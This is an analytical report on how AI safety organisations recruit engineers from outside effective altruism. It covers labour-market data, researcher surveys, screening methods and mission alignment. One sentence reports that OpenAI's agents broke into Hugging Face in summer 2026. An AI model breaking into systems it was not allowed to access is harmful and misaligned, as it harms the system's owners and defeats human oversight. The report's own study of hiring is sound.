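Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the remainder is too uncertain to distinguish confidently from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may do the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure. It is hard to separate these two explanations with the data.

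Timing is a second difficulty, because the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their old relative position by November 2022 and then fell below it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. If those falls began before ChatGPT's release that November, ChatGPT cannot have started them.

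The best evidence for AI's role is that young workers lost ground in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where people mostly use it as an assistant. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but I would not estimate how much.

The cause of the weak graduate market hardly matters to an employer filling a post this year, since the graduates are available either way, but it matters more for the next few years. If this is an ordinary slump, the surplus of juniors will disappear when companies start hiring again. If AI is the main cause, the surplus may last, but companies that train fewer juniors now will produce fewer senior engineers for safety organisations to recruit later.

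### What researchers think of AI risk

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more work on safety. In a 2016 survey, 47% of respondents thought the field should prioritise AI safety more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68%. In the AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. The samples and questions differed, so the exact increase is uncertain, but support was widespread years before the incidents of summer 2026.

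AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was about 18% because some people gave very high answers. These are guesses about something unprecedented, and AI Impacts urges caution about them.

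Only about 10% of the people invited responded. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents, after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its future. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate the method. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the 2023 round, which is mildly reassuring, but people of the same age and seniority can still differ in how much they care about the subject.

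If everyone in the final sample answered the question about safety research, 72% is about 1,140 people. In the worst case for this bias, nobody who ignored the invitation agreed with them, and supporters would make up about 6% of the addresses on the list. That would still be as many people as work in the whole AI safety field. The true share is surely higher.

But people who want more safety research may want different things. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described safety to its respondents as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". An engineer could support all of that because she wants reliable software. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, but only 46% were that concerned about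 a powerful AI with badly set goals, the danger that many safety organisations were founded to address. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer.

Many of these researchers also don't want AI development to slow down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So 63% wanted no slowdown, while 72% wanted more safety research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% held both views, because the two shares add up to 135%. An employer that assumes people who want faster progress don't care about safety could turn away a third of the field.

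### Concern and changing jobs

Employees of frontier AI companies made their concern public in July 2026 with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more soon followed. The signers came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

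Most of the signers probably do not work on safety. Glass.ai had found 373 safety staff at four of the leading labs, about a third of the number of signers. This comparison is rough, because the letter covered more companies and the labs said that Glass.ai's count was too low. Still, several hundred signers may have experience with frontier models but work on something other than safety. If even a small share of them were engineers willing to move, that would matter a great deal to an organisation like METR, which has about 35 employees.

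The letter is weak evidence that they would move, because an engineer could sign it and still be entirely happy with her job. It called for government action, and signing it required little of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed it. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording also let people sign without thinking that AI should slow down now or agreeing on how bad the risks were.

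Someone who is very worried about AI may even have a stronger reason to stay at an AI lab. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the risks. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Asked why he stayed, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, by contrast, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

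Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff, so the series can't show which response is more common. Nanda also works on safety. An engineer who builds a lab's billing system would find it harder to give Nanda's answer, even if they agreed with his estimate of the risk.

It is also uncertain whether interest lasts. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) tried to identify which researchers would still be affected by a conversation about alignment months later. Gates drew mainly on 97 interviews, called the process messy and gave up on publishing the workings.

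Asking engineers about specific jobs would be more useful than asking them again about extinction. A survey could offer each engineer a choice between two posts that differ in employer, city, salary and type of work. An engineer might choose a safety nonprofit that matched an ordinary technology company's salary, but reject it at two-thirds of that salary. Employers could not learn this from questions about priorities. Some people would still choose jobs in the survey that they would not accept in practice.

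*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes an unofficial copy of the letter's launch-day list, with 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. A safety organisation could run a cheaper test by writing to the engineers among the named signers about a specific vacancy. The number who agreed to an interview would be much better evidence of willingness than the number who signed.

### What might keep interested engineers away

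An engineer who would like the work may not know that it exists. Respondents to the 2021 survey reported moderate familiarity with the concept of AI safety on average, but a person can know the concept without having heard of METR or FAR.AI. A machine-learning engineer is likely to know that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hiring, but may never come across an organisation with four staff and one vacancy.

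Some engineers may think they need a doctorate. METR's progress report could give that impression, since it mentions recruits from top PhD programmes, but the engineering posts at METR and FAR.AI do not require one. An employer can correct the mistake with one sentence in an advert. Putting that sentence in only half of its adverts and comparing the applicants would show whether the belief was keeping anyone away.

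Location is harder to change. Many of the best-known employers are in or near San Francisco or London, and an engineer with a family in Toronto or Bangalore may rule them out before reading about the work. Visa requirements and security clearance rules, such as the British government's, reduce the pool further. Remote work would help with some posts, but it is poorly suited to security work on a closed network and makes it harder to supervise junior engineers closely.

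Effective altruism's reputation could also discourage outside engineers from applying. It suffered badly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, because the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known donors. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Engineers who know little about the movement beyond this scandal might hesitate to join an organisation they associate with effective altruism. Others may dislike the movement's ideas, or worry that they will be the only person at work who doesn't share them.

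These reactions are plausible, but the evidence that they reduce applications seems to be anecdotal. Surveys of people already in the field and interviews with applicants are of little use here, because they leave out the engineers whom EA's reputation put off. An employer would need to ask people who considered a post and decided against applying, or compare how similar groups of engineers respond to the same advert with and without a line about the organisation's links to EA.

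Suppose that EA's reputation puts off one in five people who would otherwise apply, so that an employer gets 80 applications instead of 100. Removing the problem would raise applications by 25%. Raising the share of engineers who know of the job from 10% to 20% could double applications, though only if the new people were as interested as the old ones. On these invented numbers, an employer loses more applicants because engineers don't know of the job than because of EA's reputation. Reputation would matter more if it put off more than half of the potential applicants, and it might matter more if it mostly put off experienced engineers, who have other jobs to choose from.

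EA's reputation also attracts people, so an organisation that hid its EA connections might gain some outside engineers but lose some candidates who would have applied because of those connections. Outsiders could also discover the connections at interview and wonder why nobody had mentioned them. It is probably better to describe the work well and be open about the funding, although I know of no trial that has tested this.

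### Applications after the summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 should have made safety work much better known. Newspapers around the world reported in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR's part in the investigation introduced it to people who had never heard of it. It is unclear whether more engineers then applied for safety jobs, because safety organisations rarely publish how many applications each post receives.

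Opinion among researchers does not seem to have changed dramatically. The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. In the AI Impacts survey nearly two years earlier, 34% had preferred a slower pace. However, the questions differed, and with only 103 respondents the newer figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the poll is compatible with a large shift or with none.

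Even if employers released application totals, they would need careful interpretation. Suppose an organisation received 300 applications for an engineering post in spring and 600 for a similar one in autumn. The publicity might explain the increase, but so might the shortage of entry-level jobs elsewhere, or AI tools that let a graduate send out fifty tailored applications in an evening. An employer could partly separate these explanations by asking applicants when they first heard of the organisation and recording how many years they had worked as engineers. If most of the additional 300 were recent graduates who had applied to many employers, the organisation would have twice as many applications to read but about as many candidates for a senior post as before.

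## How candidates are screened: credentials, tests and references

An engineer from outside EA can fail an AI safety organisation's hiring process because she isn't good enough, but she can also drop out for reasons that have little to do with how well she would do the job. METR's published hiring steps, which run from a code screen to an in-person trial, make it easier to see where this might happen.

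### From the application to the trial

Somebody usually has to read a candidate's application before the first test. METR doesn't list this step, but an employer with hundreds of applications must choose which to pursue. One AI safety organisation told interviewers in 2026 that it had received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Estimates of how long hiring staff spend on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading 670 would take about six to 56 hours. Someone who spends 30 seconds on an application will notice a familiar fellowship or a former colleague's name, but probably won't work out what was difficult about rebuilding a bank's payment system.

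A code screen is normally a short programming exercise that software can mark. It should be fair to outsiders, because everyone does the same exercise and the marking doesn't depend on who they are. An experienced engineer could still do badly if the exercise resembles the kind of exam puzzle she last practised at university.

The take-home test is closer to real work. METR pays candidates to do it, which matters to someone who does it in the evenings after a full-time job. METR says in its advert for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, that it evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests" and can be flexible about the in-person trial. That should suit an engineer whom nobody at METR knows.

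AI models are making take-home tests less informative. Since early 2024, Anthropic's performance engineers, who make its models run faster, have used a take-home test that asks candidates to optimise code for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have completed it and dozens of them now work at the company, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Anthropic has had to revise the test three times because its own models did too well, The Decoder reports. Earlier versions of Claude beat more than half of the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. The newest test borrows unusual constraints from programming puzzles. That may defeat the models for a while, but it makes the test less like the job. If employers respond by moving their tests into the office, engineers in distant cities will lose the stage of screening that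 suited them best.

In a technical interview, an outside engineer might explain a distributed database fluently but struggle to say why a model's test score could be misleading. This is a fair reason to reject her for a post designing experiments, but not for one keeping a computing cluster running. The behavioural interview covers how she has worked with others, and employers may also use it to judge her commitment to the mission.

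METR reimburses travel and lodging for its two-day trial and pays candidates for their time, subject to visa and other restrictions. An engineer in San Francisco can attend by taking two days' leave, but one in Bangalore may need a visa and most of a week. An engineer whose visa ties her to her current employer may not be able to accept the payment.

Outsiders are probably at the greatest disadvantage when applications are first read, because the reader has only the application to judge them by. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have published pass rates by stage and background, but any large employer could check it against its own records.

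### Whether engineers need a doctorate

Some years ago, in an online argument between people who worked at the leading labs, one said that Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team had hired self-taught machine-learning engineers, but that DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wasn't sure where this reputation had come from. As far as he could tell, DeepMind would happily hire self-taught people as research engineers, though probably not as research scientists, and its interviews tested skills.

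Shah also acknowledged that self-taught engineers might be rejected before anyone had tested them, because DeepMind received more applications than it could follow up with interviews. He said that his own recommendation would get somebody an interview, as would a sufficiently impressive piece of public work, such as a post by an engineer called Matthew Rahtz. For engineers with neither, getting an interview depended on whoever read their CV.

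The discussion then moved to what engineers could do once hired. Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, knew research engineers at DeepMind who had found it difficult to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew of people without an undergraduate degree who had been hired by OpenAI or Anthropic. Her own bad experiences at DeepMind were ostensibly due to her not having a doctorate, though she said a lack of research ability might explain them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood understood that DeepMind didn't hire research scientists without doctorates and restricted its engineers more than other labs did.

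Shah accepted the point about research scientists, but said DeepMind formally accepted equivalent practical experience. He rejected the point about restrictions, saying he could name two research engineers in safety who were leading projects. He thought people with doctorates led projects more often because they usually had more research experience and were better at research. He would have expected the same pattern if he had assigned the roles purely on ability. Richard Ngo replied that DeepMind could let some engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than OpenAI, which didn't officially distinguish between engineers and scientists.

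Counting who leads projects can't show which explanation is right, because people with doctorates would lead more of them under either one. Testing the explanations would require comparing engineers with equal research experience, some with doctorates and some without. The disagreement also matters less for general engineering posts, since nobody in the exchange claimed that DeepMind required research engineers to have a doctorate. Barnes's examples are relevant to an engineer who wants to run her own projects in five years, but they don't show that she wouldn't be hired.

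The exchange took place before Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, so current adverts are a better guide to the formal requirements. Four Google DeepMind adverts from 2026 set the same educational minimum, a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* also requires three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or research. *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* requires three years' experience, while *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* require five. Google DeepMind prefers a master's degree or doctorate for the oversight and mitigations posts. For a research scientist post on its Gemini Safety team, it wanted a doctorate "or equivalent practical experience", which is the rule Shah described.

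Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists formal education credentials among the things candidates don't need, yet later requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The two are compatible if Anthropic interprets "equivalent experience" generously, but a self-taught engineer who read only the degree requirement might not apply.

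Research requirements may exclude more outsiders than degree requirements. Google DeepMind's alignment post calls for experience working with research teams. Anthropic looks for some experience contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research, although it tells candidates they needn't have every skill. Most engineers with ten years at a bank have a degree, but many have never worked with a researcher.

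### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 were wary of bad hires because supervision was scarce. They put more weight on having worked with a candidate than on credentials. The next best thing was a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. MATS found that either gave employers much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

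MATS's interviewees had little use for ordinary academic recommendations, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. They preferred a calibrated reference, from someone who has supervised enough people in the field to recognise an unusually good one and who doesn't praise everybody. A manager at a bank may know exactly how good an engineer is, but an AI safety organisation doesn't know how that manager describes engineers who are merely competent.

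A reference can matter even to an employer with a good test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test passes 80% of suitable people and 5% of unsuitable ones. If 1,000 people who answered an advert take it, and 2% of them are suitable, about 25% of those who pass will be suitable. If 1,000 people with a trusted recommendation take it, and 20% of them are suitable, 80% of those who pass will be suitable.

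| | Answered the advert | Came with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 20 | 200 |
| Suitable people who pass | 16 | 160 |
| Unsuitable people who pass | 49 | 40 |
| Share of passes who are suitable | 25% | 80% |

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but the first group contains so many unsuitable people that, even with a 5% error rate, three in four of those who pass are unsuitable. In the second group, one in five of those who pass are unsuitable.

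No small organisation has 1,000 recommended candidates. Suppose one has 50, of whom ten are suitable, and another 1,000 people who answered the advert, of whom 20 are suitable. Each test takes an hour to mark. Marking the recommended group's tests takes 50 hours and finds eight suitable people, or about six hours for each. Marking the others takes 1,000 hours and finds 16, or more than 60 hours for each. An employer with one vacancy therefore has good reason to stop after the first group. Even without any prejudice against outsiders, it then ignores 20 suitable people, twice as many as there were in the group it tested.

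The employer could instead test everyone who answered the advert, then give a second test to the 65 who pass. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, about 13 suitable people and two or three unsuitable ones pass both. Roughly 84% of those left are suitable, slightly more than with recommendations and one test. But seven of the 20 suitable people have failed one of the tests, and the marking has taken 1,065 hours. The errors may also not be independent, since a candidate who used an AI model to pass the first coding test can probably use it to pass the second.

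The example's conclusion depends on recommended candidates being suitable ten times as often as open applicants. An employer that never hires outsiders cannot find out whether this is true of its own applicants, so it may wrongly hold a low opinion of the open pool for years.

Research on ordinary companies gives some reason to doubt that referred applicants are more skilled. *The value of hiring through employee referrals*, by Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, used personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Applicants referred by an employee were more likely to receive an offer and to accept it, even though their skills were similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, with exceptions such as producing more patents at the high-tech firms. They were also less likely to quit.

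This doesn't refute MATS's interviewees, who were talking about references from people who had watched the candidate do similar work for months. An employee at a large firm may refer a friend she has never worked with. The study is better evidence against the weaker kind of reference, from a staff member who has met the candidate at a few conferences and liked her. An earlier version of the paper, also led by Burks, found that workers refer people who resemble them, even in behaviour. Unsafe drivers, for example, referred other unsafe drivers. If most of an organisation's staff came through EA, the people they refer will mostly come from EA too.

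### What predicts performance at work

For about a century, psychologists have studied how well selection methods predict job performance. They usually report a *validity*, the correlation between candidates' scores and later ratings of their work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of this research was the standard one for more than two decades. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that many of the 1998 figures were too high. They discussed what this meant for employers in a second paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

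| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the 2022 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers in the same way. A work sample is a piece of the job, like METR's take-home tests. In about one setting in ten, a method would fall below the level in the last column.

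Even the best of these methods, with a validity of 0.42, is far from reliable. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores above the median has about a 64% chance of performing above the median. The chance is about 61% for a work sample and about 52% for years of experience, which is barely better than chance. Methods work better in combination. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across combinations of up to five common methods.

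The argument about the old figures is about *range restriction*. Suppose a company hires only people who score above 90 on a test. Its employees then have similar scores, so the scores explain little of the difference in their job performance, even if the test screened out weak candidates very well. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upward. But they usually took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, and applied it to studies of all kinds. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired using that test. Sackett and colleagues argue that these employees' scores vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, so a large adjustment makes the selection method look better than it is. Where they couldn't estimate the restriction, they made no adjustment.

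Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that making no correction also requires an assumption, that there was no restriction. They cite evidence that the amount of restriction varies by selection method. Employees' scores on cognitive tests are typically only about 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, compared with about 90% for personality traits. Earlier reviews had also found similar results in studies of applicants and of existing employees, which casts doubt on the claim that restriction is a serious problem in only one of these groups. Oh and colleagues propose estimating the spread among applicants from national data and scaling it down somewhat.

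If they are right, the true figures for tests are probably higher than the 2022 estimates. Experience ranks lowest in the table on both sets of estimates, so an employer choosing between a work test and a minimum number of years doesn't need to wait for the dispute to be settled. Requirements like METR's seven years for its senior software post therefore look doubtful as a filter, though METR accepted a portfolio or open-source work as equivalent. However, the finding comes mostly from comparing people who can already do a job, so it doesn't show that a beginner would do as well as someone with seven years' experience.

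None of these figures is specific to machine-learning engineers, and validity varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, it usually ranges from 0.18 to 0.66. Part of the reason may be that some employers design their interviews and tests much more carefully than others. If a five-person organisation writes its first take-home test in an afternoon, the test will probably be less valid than average.

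Screening for junior posts is harder still. Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. Cognitive ability tests have long been good predictors of how well people learn in training, but nobody had yet re-examined that evidence for the same range restriction problem.

*Maximum* performance is what someone can do when trying as hard as possible, while *typical* performance is how they work over a long period. Most people will try extremely hard during a two-day trial in front of a possible employer. METR can therefore learn a lot about what a candidate is capable of, but less about whether she will still be checking her experiments carefully eight months into the job. A former supervisor knows more about that, which is the best argument for references.

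### Experienced professionals who tried to enter

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed 18 professionals who were doing the same, as well as seven leaders and recruiters in the field. The professionals had about 15 years' experience on average, in areas including technology, law, government and consulting.

One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. These included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, more than the candidate would have expected for a higher post in another industry. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know about the work already submitted. A third, who had a decade of experience in product management, was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build or who would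 be impressed by it.

Three organisations said they had difficulty interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that actually measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether she knew the vocabulary. In one organisation's work trials, several candidates with impressive CVs performed surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with the research on work samples.

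Seven of the professionals eventually could no longer justify the effort. Their accounts are worth taking seriously, but the sample leans towards people with complaints, because most of them came forward after the interviewers had published an article about problems in hiring. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. And a frustrating process doesn't prove that the employer chose the wrong person.

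Few of the 18, if any, seem to have been machine-learning engineers. Many wanted work in operations, management or communications. Employers may find it harder to write a convincing test for these jobs than for programming, where candidates can at least show that their code runs.

A field-builder who had met dozens of professionals trying to change careers thought that many had the skills but lacked context, or knowledge of the field. They would take an introductory course, apply for very competitive jobs and be rejected early without explanation, sometimes for posts junior to the ones they had left. He also guessed that employers filled 30% to 50% of paid posts without an ordinary open hiring round. Someone who replied put the share above 80% for senior posts and at about 20% for junior ones. These are impressions from a few well-connected people, and they cover the wider effective altruism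 movement as well as AI safety.

By his account, context should matter less for engineers. He listed empirical technical research and information security among the areas where employers needed less of it, and strategy, fundraising and management among those where they needed more. If he is right, an outside engineer applying to maintain a computing cluster faces a smaller obstacle than a lawyer applying to run a policy team. But whoever screens the applications may still look for the same signs of familiarity in both.

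### Changing the process

Some of the employers that MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials solely to assess people for jobs. They thought these trials could screen four or five times as many candidates as existing fellowships but would produce less research. Four weeks is about a third of a three-month fellowship, so the shorter length alone would allow only about three times as many candidates. The rest of the increase would have to come from spending less on each person or taking more people at once, and either could put more pressure on supervisors.

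Other interviewees wanted longer assessments, because three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Four weeks would presumably be worse for that purpose, but it might be long enough for a general engineering post, where the employer mainly needs to know whether the candidate can navigate an unfamiliar codebase and write reliable code for other people's experiments.

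A four-week trial also favours people who can easily spare four weeks, such as recent graduates without jobs. An engineer with a mortgage and a secure position would probably have to resign or negotiate unpaid leave, with no promise of an offer at the end. Such trials would therefore bring in more juniors, whom organisations already struggle to absorb, and fewer of the experienced outsiders they say they want. Part-time contract work on evenings and weekends would suit experienced engineers better, where their employers allow it.

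A longer trial makes more sense for juniors. METR advertised a platform engineering internship in Berkeley from 31 August to 18 December 2026, at $150 an hour, which could lead to a full-time job. It didn't strictly require any single listed skill and cared more about evidence that candidates learned quickly. In nearly 16 weeks, METR can watch how someone learns, which it can't measure with a work sample at the application stage.

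MATS's interviewees also proposed that mentors give each departing fellow a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare if mentors were candid. But mentors have a reason to exaggerate, because a programme looks better when its fellows find jobs. Within a few years, evaluations could praise every fellow as highly as professors' references praise every student. A programme could guard against this by asking employers a year later how each hire had turned out and showing mentors how accurate their evaluations had been.

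An engineer who has never had a mentor in the field cannot offer a mentor's reference. She could take a fellowship, but then she would no longer be an outsider in the relevant sense. Open-source work may offer another route. METR's internship advert mentions Inspect, a tool for testing language models that anyone can contribute to. If an outside engineer fixes several difficult bugs in such a tool, the people who review her changes can compare her work with that of other contributors. An employer could treat their opinion much as it treats a mentor's.

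Rejected candidates ask for feedback more directly than for any other remedy. Seven of the people interviewed in 2026 raised it, and many applicants couldn't tell whether they had lacked a skill, described it badly or applied at the wrong time. The reason matters because an engineer who failed the code screen should practise, while one rejected on her CV might need to rewrite two sentences.

Writing individual feedback to 670 applicants at ten minutes each would take about 112 hours, and most of the benefit would go to whichever organisation they applied to next. At least one employer has tried a quicker method, sending the same general feedback to everyone it rejected at a given stage. Telling everyone who failed the take-home test that most of them hadn't checked their results, for example, would take almost no time per person. Employers could save individual comments for the final stages,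 when there are fewer candidates and each has put in many hours. Getting feedback from candidates is harder. One interviewee kept quiet about a bad process because the same organisation might later act as a reference.

Several employers could also share a test. One interviewee suggested copying the American government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which put graduates of any subject through a single national assessment. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to see whether the job suited them. In the earlier example, testing 1,000 people who answered an advert took 1,000 hours. If five organisations needed similar engineers and ran the round together, each would spend 200 hours, and the 16 suitable people who passed could fill several vacancies instead of one. The organisations would have to agree on what a good engineer looks like and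 trust one another's marking. That may be easier for programming than for research taste, so general engineering posts would be a sensible place to try it.

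## Whether an engineer in a general post must share the mission

An engineer can pass every technical test and still be rejected because the interviewers doubt her commitment to the mission. They may be right to care about this, but AI safety organisations usually call it "alignment", a word that covers at least four different things.

An engineer has *concern* if she thinks AI could do serious harm and wants to help prevent it. She has *context* if she knows the field's ideas, organisations and debates. She *agrees with the strategy* if she thinks this organisation is tackling the problem sensibly. She may also be a member of the *effective altruism* movement.

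A person can easily have one of these without the others. An engineer at a bank might worry about AI every day and never have heard of METR. Someone with five years at a frontier lab may know all the arguments and think most of them exaggerated. Some people share METR's concern about AI but reject its strategy, because they believe that testing models for the companies that build them mainly makes those companies look responsible.

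### What employers ask for

In March, METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run its cloud systems and required eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure. It listed "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" as a nice-to-have, along with skill in administering Google Workspace. It did not ask applicants to be concerned about AI risk, agree with its strategy or have any connection to EA.

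Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, does ask about commitment. Its *We're hiring* describes a 30-minute screening call about candidates' experience, accomplishments, motivations, mission alignment and practical arrangements, which can't leave more than a few minutes for the mission. For its research roles, Apollo wants direct experience of subjects such as deception and AI control. In a 2026 recruitment post also covering engineering and security, it said that candidates didn't need a formal AI safety background.

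The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact wanted evidence that candidates cared about AI safety, though they did not insist on years in the field. They looked for people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters, and who had ideally made career choices that reflected this. Their organisations couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they wanted people with some motivation besides pay.

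In more recent interviews about hiring for operations and management, senior staff at a handful of AI safety organisations disagreed about how much commitment to the mission matters. Some put commitment first, because a new employee can learn context but may never come to care. Others put professional skill first, because they thought the field's pay and uncertain career prospects already discouraged anyone who wasn't committed. The interviewers suspected that hiring managers often mistook a lack of context for a lack of concern. Most of these organisations did field-building or governance work, so these views may not apply to engineering.

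The argument that low pay keeps out uncommitted people doesn't apply everywhere. METR offered its cloud engineer between $285,548 and $428,581 a year and describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, so someone could reasonably apply for the money.

### Whether committed staff need less supervision

Senior staff at AI safety organisations have little time to supervise, so an engineer who works carefully when nobody is checking is valuable. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models this situation for employers such as schools, hospitals and charities, whose staff often care about the work as well as the pay.

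In the model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The employer can't see how hard the worker tries, so it pays a fixed wage and adds a bonus if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets satisfaction from success, but only if she cares about the employer's mission. The worker weighs the bonus and the satisfaction against the effort required.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The fixed wage is the same for everyone and can be left out. Each $1,000 of reward, whether in bonus or satisfaction, raises the chance of success by one percentage point:

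chance of success = (bonus + value of satisfaction) ÷ $100,000

Success is worth $60,000 to the employer. If the engineer has few other offers, the most profitable bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and to her. An uncommitted engineer gets no satisfaction from success, so her bonus is $30,000 and she succeeds 30% of the time. A committed engineer who values success at $20,000 gets a $20,000 bonus but succeeds 40% of the time.

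Good offers from elsewhere change this. When a rival job is attractive enough, an engineer will stay only if success brings a total reward worth $50,000. The uncommitted engineer needs all of it in money, while the committed one needs $30,000 in money.

| | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other offers, committed | $20,000 | 40% | $16,000 |
| Few other offers, uncommitted | $30,000 | 30% | $9,000 |
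| Good other offers, committed | $30,000 | 50% | $15,000 |
| Good other offers, uncommitted | $50,000 | 50% | $5,000 |

Besley and Ghatak's main result is that matching workers to a mission they care about reduces the need for incentive pay. In their hospital example, for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do, and nonprofits in the United States tied managers' pay more closely to economic performance as competition increased.

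Experienced machine-learning engineers usually have good offers from elsewhere, so the lower half of the table describes them better. In that half, a committed engineer costs less than an uncommitted one but doesn't work any harder. That saving is a weaker argument for requiring commitment than the one employers usually make, and it might not persuade an employer with plenty of money.

The model's assumptions only partly fit a general engineering post. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can't observe effort. That is partly true of an engineer, since her manager won't know how carefully she thought about a design. But colleagues review her code, and they notice when the computing cluster stops working. Besley and Ghatak also assume that employers pay by results. An engineer on a plain salary gets no bonus, so if the model were literally true, she would do nothing unless she was committed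 to the mission. In practice, even an uncommitted engineer probably takes some pride in her work, and she knows that her manager can promote or dismiss her.

The example assumes that all engineers are equally able, which fits this case badly because employers recruit outside EA largely to find better engineers. If the uncommitted engineer is good enough that her successes are worth $80,000 to the employer instead of $60,000, the extra $20,000 of output makes up for the $20,000 that commitment is worth. The employer then gains exactly as much from her as from the committed engineer, whatever other offers they have. An employer should therefore ask how much ability it would give up to get commitment.

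Besley and Ghatak also assume that employers can see who is motivated, which is probably their least realistic assumption. An interviewer can judge motivation only from the candidate's answers and past choices.

### When the instructions run out

A manager can't foresee every decision an engineer will face. People who want committed staff argue that an engineer who cares about the purpose of the work will choose better when nobody has told her what to do.

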